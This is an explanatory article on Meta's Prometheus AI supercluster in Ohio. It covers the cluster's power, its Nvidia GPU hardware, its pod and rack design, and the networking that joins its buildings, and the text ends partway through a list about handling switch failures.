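# Prometheus, Meta's gigawatt-scale AI supercluster in Ohio

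## What is Prometheus, and why did Meta build it?

Prometheus is a group of linked data centers in New Albany, Ohio, where Meta trains its largest AI models. It is a supercluster, a set of many thousands of processors, often in several buildings, on a network fast enough for all of them to work on one training job. Lee, Bayani and colleagues reported in *Inside Prometheus*, a post on Meta's engineering blog dated 19 October 2026, that the first phase was complete, that hundreds of thousands of processors were in place and that the full cluster would have roughly one million. Meta trained its Muse models, including its new frontier model, Muse Wonder, on the first phase.

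The processors sit in conventional data center buildings, newer ones designed for AI, and quickly built "rapid deployment structures", all connected by miles of optical fiber. Meta calls the cluster "gigawatt-scale" because it is meant to use a gigawatt of electricity, but it has not reached that target yet. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, a timeline that the research group compiles from satellite images and regulatory filings, puts the power available to the computers at 471 megawatts at the end of August 2026 and projects a full gigawatt for 2028.

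### Processors, racks and gigawatts

These processors are graphics processing units, or GPUs. An ordinary processor, or CPU, mostly fetches and stores data, while a GPU does arithmetic on whole lists and tables of numbers at once. A neural network consists almost entirely of such arithmetic. Meta wrote in a 2025 history of its infrastructure that a GPU can perform orders of magnitude more computation than a CPU.

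Data centers keep their servers in racks, tall cabinets with shared power and network connections. One pair of Meta's racks for Nvidia's GB200 system holds 72 GPUs and draws about 140 kilowatts, or just under two kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the racks' other equipment. A megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts, enough for seven such pairs. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, which Quartz (2026) compares to the output of a large nuclear power plant. That much power would supply around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

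Meta's phrase "1-gigawatt cluster" could refer to the power drawn by the computers alone or by the whole site. Epoch AI finds that a whole site typically draws about 1.3 times as much as its computers, because of cooling and other overheads. Meta's two headline figures are also inconsistent at GB200 power levels. A gigawatt runs about half a million GPUs at two kilowatts each, and a million would need nearly two gigawatts before any cooling. Perhaps the site will end up well beyond one gigawatt, or perhaps Meta counts the two chips inside each Blackwell GPU separately.

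### What the cluster computes

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them slightly, many times, until the model performs well. Most of the basic ability comes from pre-training, in which the model predicts each fragment of an enormous body of text and other data from the fragments before it, and software adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.

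Reinforcement learning usually follows pre-training. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a faulty program, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Much of the work is generating the attempts, which separate groups of machines can do without synchronizing. Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) point out in *Meta Superintelligence*, a report from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, that data centers across the United States can contribute to this stage asynchronously. Pre-training is therefore the strongest reason to connect so many machines in one cluster.

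A frontier model is too large for the memory of one GPU, so a group of GPUs holds each full copy, known as a model replica, and the cluster runs many replicas side by side. In the standard synchronized method, one step of pre-training goes like this:

1. Each replica receives its own batch of training data.
2. The replica's GPUs run the batch through the model, measure the error, and calculate for every parameter which way and how far to change it. This set of corrections is the gradient.
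3. The replicas exchange their gradients over the network and average them.
4. Every replica applies the same average to its parameters, which keeps all the copies identical, and the next step begins.

The average needs every gradient, so no replica can move on until the slowest one has finished. Software can overlap some of the exchange with the computing, but leaving that aside:

*time per step = computing time of the slowest GPU + time to exchange results*

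Adding GPUs lets the cluster process more data in each step, but it also raises the chance that a slow one, which engineers call a straggler, will delay the step. Suppose each GPU has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a hiccup in any given step, independently of the others. With 72 GPUs, hiccups would delay about one step in 1,400. With 24,576, the size of the clusters Meta built in 2023, they would delay 22 percent of steps, and with 129,000, the size of the cluster that followed, 72 percent.

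The other half of the formula depends on the network. Meta (2024) tested its 24,576-GPU clusters with AllGather, an operation in which every GPU collects data from all the others. Small clusters immediately reached more than 90 percent of the expected bandwidth, while large ones initially ranged from 10 to 90 percent. At 10 percent, an exchange takes nine times as long as at 90, and expensive processors are idle for much of that time. Meta's engineers changed the job scheduler to account for where machines were in the network, which kept more traffic off the upper layers of switches. After they also changed the routing and Nvidia's communication software, the large clusters reached 90 percent too.

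Synchronization also affects the electricity supply, because GPUs that compute and pause together raise and lower their power use together. TweakTown, summarizing Meta's paper on its Llama 3 language model, reported that power use during training swung by up to tens of megawatts as tens of thousands of GPUs changed their consumption at once. In the same run, midday temperature changes shifted training performance by 1 to 2 percent.

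Outright hardware failures are also more disruptive in AI training than in web services. If a web server breaks, software can send the user's request to another machine, and for two decades Meta bought cheap, unreliable hardware on that assumption. But a single fault can halt a synchronized training job, which then has to restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, and repeat any work done since. During 54 days of Llama 3 training on 16,384 GPUs, Meta recorded 419 unexpected component failures, about one every three hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures*. At the same rate per GPU, a job on 200,000 GPUs would fail about every fifteen minutes and spend much of its time restarting. This is a crude extrapolation, since Prometheus has different hardware and Meta has worked on reliability since then.

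### Meta's earlier clusters

Meta's first AI clusters had 4,000 GPUs each and trained the models that rank posts and recommend videos. A typical job used only 128 GPUs. When the company turned to large language models in 2022, jobs grew from 128 GPUs to 2,000 and then 4,000 within a few weeks. A research cluster that Meta made public the same year had 16,000 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs and helped train the early Llama models.

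From then on, the size of each new cluster depended on how much electricity Meta could bring to one place. In late 2023 its engineers designed a cluster to use all the power in a single data center building, typically in the low tens of megawatts. That was enough for 24,576 Nvidia H100 GPUs. They built two, one with InfiniBand networking and the other with a form of Ethernet, partly to learn which suited large-scale training. Both worked, and Meta trained Llama 3 on the Ethernet cluster.

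Meta's researchers were meanwhile finding that more computation in pre-training produced better models, and they wanted another order of magnitude. No single building could supply that much. Meta usually builds its data centers in groups of five or more identical buildings, so it emptied five that were in use and combined them into one cluster of 129,000 H100s, about five times the size of its predecessors. Yee Jiun Song, a Meta vice president who later co-wrote the October 2026 post, described the work at a conference. According to Converge Digest's *AI Infrastructure Summit* (2025), crews moved the existing workloads elsewhere, dug trenches for fiber and quadrupled the network's capacity, and Meta designed custom robots to move the racks. The outlet dates the cluster to 2023, but 2024 is more likely because Meta's own history places it after the pair of 24,576-GPU clusters from late 2023.

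Even a whole group of Meta's buildings supplies only a small fraction of a gigawatt, so Prometheus also uses weatherproof tents and space in other companies' data centers nearby.

### Why Meta wanted a gigawatt

Meta's researchers say the company built Prometheus because computing power is the key to better models. Patel and colleagues add that by mid-2025 Meta had fallen behind the leading AI laboratories and had lost its lead in openly downloadable models to the Chinese company DeepSeek. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, concluded that the company was short of talent and computing power, and set out to buy both.

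The same report gives some reason to think that a shortage of GPUs was only part of Meta's trouble. Meta's largest model of that period, Llama 4 Behemoth, failed, and Patel and colleagues attribute this to how it handled long texts, how it divided work among its specialized parts, poorly cleaned training data, and weak coordination of experiments. A bigger cluster doesn't directly fix any of these problems. It does let researchers run more and larger experiments, and Patel and colleagues say OpenAI had a real advantage in total computing power.

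Patel and colleagues, who published on 11 July 2025, had learned the name Prometheus from people inside Meta's infrastructure organization. Three days later, Zuckerberg confirmed it on Threads, Meta's social network: "We're calling the first one Prometheus and it's coming online in '26" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Will Build Gigawatt-Size Data Centers*, 2025). Carroll (2025) reported in *Meta's Prometheus and Hyperion Superclusters Aim for Multi-Gigawatts* that he promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing and to give Meta's researchers more of it per person than anyone else's. He also announced a second cluster, Hyperion, which Meta intends to expand to five gigawatts over several years.

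### From web traffic to Muse

Meta broke ground on its first data center in New Albany in 2017, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, and kept expanding the campus. Lee and colleagues write that it was still a conventional site running web traffic two years before their post. Epoch AI, cited in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), estimates that the site's purpose changed in early 2025, some months before Zuckerberg discussed it publicly.

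The project involved more than conversion. Epoch AI's timeline begins with two buildings on land that Meta started clearing in April 2022, and it also includes leased buildings and rows of tents that went up in 2025 and 2026. The first building probably began operating in September 2025. The site had about 76 megawatts of computing power by mid-October and about 368 by mid-January 2026. Epoch AI infers these dates from signs such as finished roofs, installed cooling equipment and cars in the parking lot, so each could be off by weeks or more. If they are roughly right, Prometheus was partly running before the year in which Zuckerberg had promised it.

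Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), a February post about the cluster's network, said that it would connect "tens of thousands of GPUs". By October, Meta was reporting hundreds of thousands already installed and about a million to come. Taken at face value, the two posts mean that Prometheus grew several times over in eight months.

The outside estimates do not show growth like that. Epoch AI's estimate of the power available for computing rose 28 percent between January and the end of August, from 368 to 471 megawatts. At two kilowatts per GPU, 368 megawatts could already have supported about 184,000 GPUs. Some of the increase in GPUs could still be real, because Epoch AI estimates what the buildings can power, and Meta may have taken months to fill them. But "tens of thousands" was most likely a loose phrase in a post about switches and cables, which would make it a poor baseline for measuring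 the cluster's growth.

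## What hardware is in the racks?

Prometheus runs on two generations of Nvidia hardware, and Lee and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that a third would arrive soon. All three arrange GPUs in groups of 72, while Meta's earlier H100 servers had groups of eight. Catalina, Meta's version of the first generation, has twice as many CPUs as Nvidia's own design and twice the network bandwidth, and takes up two racks instead of one.

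### From 8 GPUs to 72

Each group of 72 is an NVLink domain, named after Nvidia's fastest connection between GPUs. Every GPU has 18 NVLink connections to a set of switch chips, which link it to every other GPU in the group. The hardware news site Wccftech puts the total bandwidth at 1,800 gigabytes per second per GPU, double that of the H100's generation. That figure adds both directions together, so a GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second while receiving another 900. A GPU in Catalina can send 100 gigabytes per second over the network that leads out of the racks.

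Nvidia's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* compares the GPUs in a domain to cores on a single chip, and Lee and colleagues likewise describe them as acting like one accelerator. But the domain is still 72 processors with separate memories, and software has to divide the model among them. One common method is to split every layer of the model. A layer multiplies its input by large tables of parameters, and the GPUs can share that work as follows:

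1. Each GPU stores one slice of the table.
2. All the GPUs multiply the same input by their own slices.
3. They exchange their partial results and combine them into the layer's output.
4. The output becomes the input to the next layer, and the process repeats.

GPUs that each hold a slice of the same layer have to exchange data at every layer, whereas replicas exchange gradients only once per training step. The GPUs can do little else until each exchange finishes, so over slow links they would spend much of their time waiting. Engineers therefore usually keep the slices of a layer within one NVLink domain. With H100s, that limited them to splitting a layer across eight GPUs.

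It also limited how much memory each GPU could access quickly. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes in total, at 80 gigabytes each, while Nvidia lists 13.4 terabytes for the 72 GPUs of a GB200 system. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs two terabytes for the parameters alone. That is more than three H100 servers can hold but less than a sixth of the GB200 system's memory, leaving the rest for gradients, intermediate results and other data that training requires.

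The larger domain is especially useful for mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many small neural networks, called experts, and each fragment of text passes through only a few of them. The experts are on different GPUs, so fragments constantly move between GPUs. If the software spreads the experts evenly over 72 GPUs in nine servers of eight, and fragments go to them at random, 64 of the 72 destinations are in another server and 89 percent of the traffic has to use the slower network between servers. In a 72-GPU domain, all of the traffic can use NVLink.

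Meta planned its GB200 hardware with these models in mind. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta region with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs and uses mixture-of-experts models to represent its workload. The region has five conventional data center buildings and belongs to a one-gigawatt buildout, which fits New Albany, but the paper never names Prometheus, so linking the region to it is an inference.

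In Ardestani and colleagues' planning figures, one GB200 GPU does 2.4 times as much pre-training work as an H100. This compares whole systems, and they credit the newer system's efficiency to faster arithmetic, more network bandwidth and larger NVLink domains together, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the move to 72-GPU domains.

### Inside a Catalina pod

Meta calls a complete set of 72 GPUs a pod. Arnold and Bowman (2025), in *Meta's Catalina Platform (NVL72)*, presented its design at Hot Chips, a conference for chip engineers. The pod has two racks of 36 GPUs. Each rack holds 18 compute trays, which are flat servers that slide in like drawers, and each tray contains:

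- two Blackwell GPUs, the processors in Nvidia's GB200 system
- two Grace CPUs, one for each GPU, which prepare data and manage the GPUs' work
- four network cards for the back-end network, which carries training traffic between NVLink domains
- two network cards for the front-end network, which handles storage and general traffic.

Each GPU has two back-end cards that run at 400 gigabits per second each, for a total of 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second. The front end provides another 200 gigabits per second per GPU.

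Each rack also contains nine trays of NVLink switches. Cables between the two racks join both sets of switches, so the 72 GPUs form a single domain. Copper cables connect the compute trays to two front-end switches in the same rack. Optical fiber runs from the back-end cards through a patch panel to switches in a separate rack at the end of the row. Wccftech's *Meta's Catalina Pod AI System Couples NVIDIA's Blackwell GB200 NVL72*, a report on the talk, adds that power supply shelves sit at the top and bottom of each rack. In the older buildings, two cabinets of cooling equipment stand beside each rack, so a full pod takes up six cabinets.

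Meta's published power figures for Catalina measure different things. Meta (2024) announced a rack design that could support up to 140 kilowatts. The version that Arnold and Bowman presented the next year could supply 93.5 kilowatts per rack. Ardestani and colleagues budget 49.2 kilowatts per rack for actual use, or about 98 for the pair of racks. If every component ran at full power at once, a rack would reach 72 kilowatts and the pair 144.

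So 140 kilowatts for a pair of racks is close to the maximum, and normal consumption should be well below that. Two kilowatts per GPU is still a reasonable rule of thumb for a whole site, because network switches, storage, support servers and cooling also use power. Dividing the region's 150 megawatts by its 83,000 GPUs gives 1.8 kilowatts each.

### Why Meta doubled the CPUs

In 2024, Nvidia contributed its GB200 rack and tray designs to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. Meta kept the GPUs and the size of the domain but changed much of what surrounds them. Its two-rack variant is called Ariel.

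| For each group of 72 GPUs | Nvidia's reference design | Catalina |
|---|---|---|
| Racks, excluding cooling | 1 | 2 |
| GPUs per compute tray | 4 | 2 |
| Grace CPUs | 72 GPUs share 36 | 72 |
| NVLink switch chips | 18 | 36 |
| GPU memory | 13.4 TB | 13.4 TB |
| CPU memory | 17.3 TB | 34.6 TB |
| Back-end bandwidth per GPU | 400 Gb/s | 800 Gb/s |

According to Ardestani and colleagues, the main reason for the change was the last row. In these systems the network cards connect through the CPU, and a Grace CPU has a limited number of connections, so Meta could attach only two 400-gigabit back-end cards to each one. In the reference design two GPUs share a CPU, which leaves each GPU with the equivalent of one card. Meta therefore had to pair each GPU with its own CPU to give it two cards.

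Lee and colleagues add that the GB200 system had scaled up nearly every other dimension of the hardware. Faster GPUs finish their calculations sooner, so if the network stays the same, they spend a larger share of each step waiting for it. Lee and colleagues also say the Ariel variant let Meta deploy 800 gigabits per GPU before the rest of the industry.

A region with 83,000 GPUs needs about 2,300 Catalina racks, not counting the cooling cabinets, compared with 1,150 of Nvidia's. The additional equipment also uses more electricity. Ardestani and colleagues allow 100 watts for a CPU with its memory and a little over 500 for an NVLink switch chip, so the 36 extra CPUs and 18 extra switch chips in a pod use about 13 of the roughly 112 kilowatts for all its components. Without them, the same site could probably power about a tenth more GPUs. The extra network cards also use power, but Meta keeps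 the amount confidential.

At a site with a fixed power supply, the faster network has to speed up training by about 10 percent to be worthwhile. Ardestani and colleagues projected how much faster training would be at 100 gigabytes per second than at 50, and plotted the gain against cluster size. They chose the faster network because they expected the region to become part of a one-gigawatt cluster.

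A simplified example shows why bandwidth matters more in a larger cluster. Suppose that, at 50 gigabytes per second, a training step consists of 90 milliseconds of computing and 10 milliseconds of exchanging gradients. Doubling the bandwidth cuts the exchange to 5 milliseconds and makes training about 5 percent faster. If the same batch is instead divided among twice as many model replicas, each replica has half as much computing to do, but its gradient is as large as before. The step then takes 55 milliseconds, and doubling the bandwidth cuts it to 50, which makes training 10 percent faster. With four times the original number of replicas, the gain is 18 percent.

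These numbers are only illustrative, and two things would reduce the gain. Training software can do part of the exchange while the GPUs are still computing, and Ardestani and colleagues assume Meta's software does this well. Engineers can also enlarge the batch as they add GPUs, which keeps every replica busy for longer, although beyond some point larger batches do little to improve the model. Even so, the example suggests doubling the bandwidth could be a good investment for Prometheus even if it would be a poor one for a small cluster.

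The additional CPUs also bring another 17 terabytes of memory, which the GPUs can read directly. This memory is much slower than the GPUs' own, but it can hold data that they don't need immediately. Nvidia lists up to 512 gigabytes per second for each CPU's memory and 8 terabytes per second for each GPU's. Spreading 72 GPUs over two racks also reduces the heat in each, which must have helped in buildings that Meta had designed for air cooling.

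### GB300 and Vera Rubin

The second platform in Prometheus is almost certainly Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which comes between GB200 and the forthcoming Vera Rubin system and also has 72 GPUs. StorageNewsletter's *Meta Builds AI Infrastructure with Nvidia* (2026) reported in February that Meta would deploy GB300 systems, using an architecture shared by its own data centers and those of Nvidia's cloud partners.

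The table compares Nvidia's standard versions. It lists speeds in petaflops (quadrillions of arithmetic operations per second) for two number formats. FP8 uses eight bits per number and FP4 uses four, which makes FP4 calculations faster but less precise.

| | GB200 | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum power per GPU | 1,200 W | 1,400 W | not established |
| GPU memory, all 72 GPUs | 13.4 TB | 20 TB | about 20 TB |
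| NVLink bandwidth per GPU | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| FP8 speed per GPU | 5 petaflops | 5 petaflops | about 17 petaflops |
| FP4 speed per GPU | 10 petaflops | 15 petaflops | about 35 petaflops |
| Back-end bandwidth per GPU | 400 Gb/s | 800 Gb/s | at least 1,600 Gb/s |

Nvidia lists the memory and total NVLink bandwidth of the two Blackwell systems, and the GB300's FP4 speed. The GB200's maximum power comes from Ardestani and colleagues, and the GB300's maximum power and FP8 speed come from SemiAnalysis. The Rubin speeds are estimates derived from SemiAnalysis's comparison with the GB200. None of these figures were measured at Prometheus, and GPUs will run below their rated speeds in real training.

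GB300 has about 50 percent more memory than GB200 and is 50 percent faster in FP4, but it is no faster in FP8. Its maximum GPU power is 17 percent higher, so at full power it does about 14 percent less FP8 arithmetic per watt. A lower power limit could change this comparison. If Meta pre-trains its models in FP8, as its power tests on GB200 might suggest, GB300's main advantages are its memory and network.

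The extra memory helps with large mixture-of-experts models and with long texts, which make the GPUs store more intermediate data. SemiAnalysis ranks GB300 as Nvidia's best system for running finished models until Vera Rubin arrives. Reinforcement learning also requires running the model a great deal, so Meta may gain more from GB300 there than in pre-training.

The newer system also removed the main reason for Catalina's unusual design. Nvidia's standard GB300 system has 72 network cards that run at 800 gigabits per second each, and only 36 CPUs. Meta had doubled its CPUs and racks to get that bandwidth one generation earlier. Because GB300 can match Catalina's network speed, the two are easier to use in the same cluster.

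SemiAnalysis estimates that each GB300 GPU, with its share of other equipment, uses 2.12 kilowatts. At that rate, a gigawatt is enough for about 470,000 GPUs, less than half of the million Meta plans.

Vera Rubin is a much larger step. SemiAnalysis estimates that it is about 3.5 times as fast as GB200 in FP4 and FP8, but only 1.6 times as fast in the more precise FP16, so the benefit for training depends heavily on how low a precision Meta can use without harming its models. Memory capacity is the same as GB300's. Sun's notes on the hardware at the CES trade show in January 2026 list four GPUs, two CPUs and eight network cards in each tray, which is again one CPU for every two GPUs. They also give 200 petaflops of "AI compute" per tray, or 50 per GPU, well above the 35 implied by SemiAnalysis's FP4 comparison. This discrepancy is a good reason to be wary of speeds given without a number format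 and test conditions.

Power is harder to determine. Ardestani and colleagues mention Vera Rubin as an example of hardware that data center operators must plan for six to twelve months ahead, often without access to the chips and with limited performance and power data from the vendor. Lee and colleagues describe Meta's coming platform as "based on" Nvidia's, so it may differ from the standard rack, as Catalina does.

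Mixing GPU generations could complicate Meta's plan for a million GPUs "all functioning in lockstep", as Lee and colleagues put it. If a synchronized job gave every GPU the same amount of FP8 work, a Rubin GPU running at its rated speed would finish in less than a third of the time a GB200 needed, then wait for the GB200 to finish. Meta could give the newer GPUs larger shares of the work, or run separate jobs on each generation. GB200 and GB300 are easier to combine because their FP8 speeds are the same.

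### Does Prometheus use Meta's own chips?

Meta also designs its own AI chips, called the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA), but there is no public evidence that they are used for training on Prometheus. The GPU platforms that Lee and colleagues list for the cluster, including the one still to come, are all Nvidia's.

The most relevant chip is MTIA 300, the first in the family that Meta optimized for training recommendation models. Language models need enormous amounts of arithmetic, but in a recommendation model, over 99 percent of the parameters can be in lookup tables spread across many chips, and communication between the chips is the bottleneck (Krishnamurthy and Bland, *MTIA 300*, 2026). MTIA 300 therefore has twelve network interfaces inside the chip package and separate engines for communication, whereas on a GPU, communication and calculation compete for the same circuits.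 Large calculations on MTIA 300 slow down by less than 0.5 percent while the chip is communicating.

MTIA 300 can send 200 gigabytes per second between racks, twice as much as a GPU in Catalina. That speed would also help language models, but Meta built the chip for a different balance of work, and it would be a surprising choice for pre-training Muse.

Meta uses MTIA widely elsewhere. In an August 2025 talk covered by Converge Digest, Bland discussed both Prometheus and Meta's custom chips, but as parts of the company's overall infrastructure. Ardestani and colleagues say they have applied their power-planning method to Meta's internal accelerator and to GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, but don't name the sites. The New Albany campus served Meta's apps before its conversion, so some MTIA chips may run recommendation models there without being part of the supercluster.

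## How do GPUs in separate buildings work as one machine?

The back-end network lets any GPU in Prometheus exchange data with any other. It has several layers of switches inside each building, and above them another layer, backend aggregation or BAG, which joins the buildings. Meta wrote in 2025 that the infrastructure should look like "one gigantic GPU" to the model. Prometheus only partly achieves this, because bandwidth falls with distance:

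| Where the data is going | Most that each GPU can send |
|---|---|
| Same NVLink domain | 7,200 Gb/s |
| Another domain in the same building | 800 Gb/s |
| Another building, if every GPU sends at once | about 178 Gb/s |

The first figure is NVLink's 900 gigabytes per second, converted to bits. The last results from oversubscription, meaning that the GPUs in a building can together send about 4.5 times as much data as the links out of it can carry. Training across buildings therefore works well only if the software keeps the heaviest traffic local.

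### From one GPU's memory to another's

Meta's back-end network moves data between GPUs using remote direct memory access (RDMA). The sending network card reads the data straight from one GPU's memory, and the receiving card writes it straight into another's. In ordinary networking, the operating system copies data between a program's memory and the network card, which occupies the CPU and adds delay. Meta runs RDMA over Ethernet, the same family of technology that connects office computers, a combination called RoCE.

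Ardestani and colleagues describe three levels of switches in their 150-megawatt region. With BAG on top, data takes this route to a GPU in another building:

1. The network card reads the data and cuts it into small packets.
2. The packets travel over fiber to a rack switch at the end of the row.
3. The rack switch spreads them over several fabric switches, which connect the rack switches in one part of the building.
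4. The fabric switches pass them up to spine switches, which connect the different parts.
5. The spine switches send them out of the building to BAG switches.
6. The BAG switches forward them to spine switches in the destination building, and the packets go down through a fabric switch and a rack switch.
7. The receiving network card writes them into the other GPU's memory.

A packet sent between GPUs in separate buildings passes through seven switches, or eight if the buildings are in distant groups, because it then crosses a BAG switch at each end. A packet that stays within one building passes through at most five, and only one if both GPUs are on the same rack switch.

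Each GPU in a Catalina pod has two network cards. Ardestani and colleagues write that each card forms its own plane, which is a separate, parallel copy of the network. If a GPU loses its link to one plane, it should still be able to communicate through the other at half speed.

### Why packets take many paths

Data can take many routes between two rack switches. A conventional Ethernet switch chooses one with a hash, a formula that turns the addresses in a packet's header into a link number. All the packets in one transfer have the same addresses, so they follow the same route and arrive in order. On a network that serves websites, millions of small transfers spread fairly evenly over the links.

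AI training instead produces a few enormous transfers, which engineers call elephant flows. Suppose eight of them reach a switch with eight outgoing links, and each flow could fill a link by itself. If the hash assigns them at random, the chance that each gets its own link is about 1 in 400. On average, nearly three links stay empty, while flows that share a link run at half speed or less. The exchange takes as long as its slowest flow.

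Meta tried several remedies, described in a post on its newer network design (Meta, 2025). Engineers first assigned each destination to a fixed link, which worked until a link failed and the switches went back to hashing. Routing based on the load on each link was hard to tune and delivered packets out of order, which is bad for standard RDMA. Engineers also tried calculating routes before each job started, but this reacted slowly to failures and became too complex as the network grew.

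A more thorough solution is packet spraying. The switch sends successive packets of the same transfer over different links, so in the example above each link carries an eighth of every flow, and all eight are equally busy whatever the addresses. But delays differ slightly between routes, so packets can arrive out of order, and something has to restore the order or make it irrelevant. Meta has built two kinds of fabric (the switch network within a building), which handle this differently.

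### The scheduled fabric

The older design is the Disaggregated Scheduled Fabric (DSF), which Meta (2024) presented at that year's Open Compute Project summit. It avoids congestion by holding data back until there is room for it:

1. The rack switch next to the sender puts each packet in a queue for the particular port the packet has to reach.
2. It asks the rack switch at the destination for credit, which is permission to send a certain amount.
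3. The destination switch grants credit as capacity becomes available.
4. The sender's rack switch cuts the packets into smaller cells and sprays them over all the available links.
5. The destination switch puts the packets back together and delivers them in order.

The GPUs and their network cards are not involved in this and exchange ordinary Ethernet packets with their rack switches. Meta explains that the whole fabric appears to the GPUs and cards as one very large switch.

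Suppose two GPUs each try to send 800 gigabits per second to a third, which can receive only 800 in total. In a conventional network, the excess piles up in switches along the way and delays traffic to other GPUs. With DSF, the excess waits in the senders' rack switches, which have large memories, called deep buffers, to hold it. The separate queues also keep data for a busy GPU from blocking data for an idle one.

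One such fabric connects up to 18,432 GPUs, or 256 NVLink domains, and Meta has built these fabrics at the scale of whole data center buildings. The fabric is non-blocking, so all the GPUs can send data to other GPUs in the building at once, each at its full 800 gigabits per second.

A broken link could upset this balance. In Meta's small example, each rack switch connects to two fabric switches, and one of those two connections fails. The layers above can now receive twice as much traffic for that rack switch as they can deliver. Each switch with this mismatch stops advertising some of its routes to the destination, and the switches that feed it then do the same. Once these changes reach the rack switches in the other half of the network, those switches can use only 50 percent of their capacity for that destination. The excess never enters the fabric, so traffic to other destinations can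 continue at full speed.

### The non-scheduled fabric

Meta (2025) introduced the Non-Scheduled Fabric (NSF) at the following year's summit and named Prometheus as a cluster NSF would support. NSF also has three layers of switches but doesn't use credits, so the network card sends data right away. The switches use adaptive routing, which shifts traffic toward less busy paths. They are simpler and have shallow buffers, so they can store little data when a path is full.

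NSF's main advantage is low delay. In DSF, a request and a grant have to cross the network before the switch can release the data. IEEE ComSoc's *OCP 2025 Meta keynote* (2025) likewise contrasts DSF's scheduling with NSF's low latency. However, NSF has less protection when many GPUs send to the same place at once. With NSF, packets that take different paths can also reach the network card out of order, whereas DSF restores the order beforehand.

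Prometheus probably uses both DSF and NSF. In its February 2026 post about the cluster, Meta says that BAG connects the two types of fabric and gives an example of each. The DSF example has five buildings, which could hold about 92,000 GPUs at 18,432 each. The region Ardestani and colleagues describe also has five buildings and holds 83,000 GPUs, with the same bandwidth per GPU and number of planes as the DSF example. So the conventional buildings may well use DSF and newer parts of the cluster NSF, but Meta has not published which buildings use which.

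### How BAG joins the buildings

BAG switches are much larger than those below them. Each is a modular chassis with up to 432 800-gigabit-per-second ports, and its line cards use Broadcom's Jericho3 chips. SemiAnalysis reported in July 2025 that Meta was joining its Ohio sites into one back-end network with Arista 7808 switches, which also contain Broadcom chips. Meta's description is consistent with that report, but Meta doesn't name the switches' manufacturer.

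In a DSF building, the fabric connects to BAG through an "edge pod", a group of switches that translates between the scheduled fabric and ordinary Ethernet. In an NSF building, the spine switches connect to BAG directly. Meta places BAG switches in several locations, each serving nearby buildings, and connects these locations to one another.

Meta gives 16 to 48 petabits per second as an example of the capacity BAG can provide between two regions, its term for groups of data center buildings. A petabit is a million gigabits, so this would require 20,000 to 60,000 links of 800 gigabits per second. At the lower end, each region would need at least 47 of the large switches, even if they had no other connections. It's unclear how much of this capacity Meta has installed at Prometheus.

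The lower figure, 16 petabits per second, is nearly enough to carry everything a DSF region can send to one other region, assuming Meta counts only one direction. With 4.5:1 oversubscription, five full buildings can send about 16.4 petabits per second to BAG. Traffic to several regions would have to share that capacity.

#### Planar and spread layouts

Meta connects BAG switches in either a planar layout, where each switch connects to one counterpart in the other region, or a spread layout, where each connects to several.

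Suppose each region has eight BAG switches. In the planar layout, if switch 3 in the first region fails, switch 3 in the second loses its entire connection to the first, and the network must steer traffic away from it. In a fully spread layout, every switch in the second region loses an eighth of its links to the first but can still reach it through the other seven switches. Both layouts lose an eighth of their total capacity. The spread layout leaves more routes open, but the planar layout is easier to manage. Meta chooses between them based on the site's size and the available fiber.

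#### Routing by capacity

BAG switches use a version of the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks across the internet use to exchange lists of the destinations they can reach. Meta's switches also send neighboring switches the amount of bandwidth they have toward each destination, and the neighbors divide traffic in proportion to that bandwidth.

Dividing traffic according to each route's capacity matters most after a failure. Suppose there are two routes with eight 800-gigabit links each, and four links on one route break. If switches kept dividing traffic equally, the damaged route would fill up at 3.2 terabits per second, so the two routes together could carry only 6.4 before packets began to queue. Sending two thirds of the traffic over the intact route lets them carry 9.6, the full capacity of the remaining links.

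At this level there are no DSF credits, and elephant flows can again collide on individual links. Meta considers this less serious here because much less traffic reaches BAG. In 2025 its engineers were developing "Hyperports", which make several 800-gigabit ports act as a single faster one. If four ports were combined, a hash could no longer overload one and leave the other three idle.

#### Long cables and deep buffers

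Standard RoCE relies on the network not to drop packets. When a switch's buffer is nearly full, the switch sends a pause signal to the one that feeds it. Packets keep arriving while the signal travels to the feeding switch and while packets already sent finish crossing the cable, so the buffer needs enough spare room to hold a full round trip's worth of packets.

Light takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometer through fiber. On a 500-meter cable, an 800-gigabit link delivers about half a megabyte during a round trip. On a 30-kilometer cable it delivers 30 megabytes, so a switch with 432 such links would need 13 gigabytes of spare memory to hold that much data from every link.

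That is why BAG has deep-buffer switches. Each BAG location is close to its own buildings, so the shallow-buffer NSF switches need only short cables. According to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*, Meta executive Rabinovitsj linked NSF to the challenge of building clusters "across such huge distances". Judging by the published design, though, the long distances are possible mostly because of BAG. Meta said in 2025 that it was connecting regions tens of kilometers apart, but it didn't give distances for Prometheus.

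#### Encryption and failures

BAG switches encrypt the traffic they send to each other with MACsec, a standard that protects each Ethernet link separately. A switch decrypts data on arrival and encrypts it again before sending it over the next protected link. Meta says it encrypts this traffic to meet its network security requirements. Links between regions are presumably the most exposed, since their fiber runs outside the data center buildings.

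A switch that fails completely is fairly easy to route around. A more troublesome case is a switch that has lost its connection to a building but still advertises a route there. Other switches keep sending it packets, which disappear, and engineers call this blackholing. Meta has two main defenses:

- Draining: Meta moves traffic off the affected BAG plane and onto the others.
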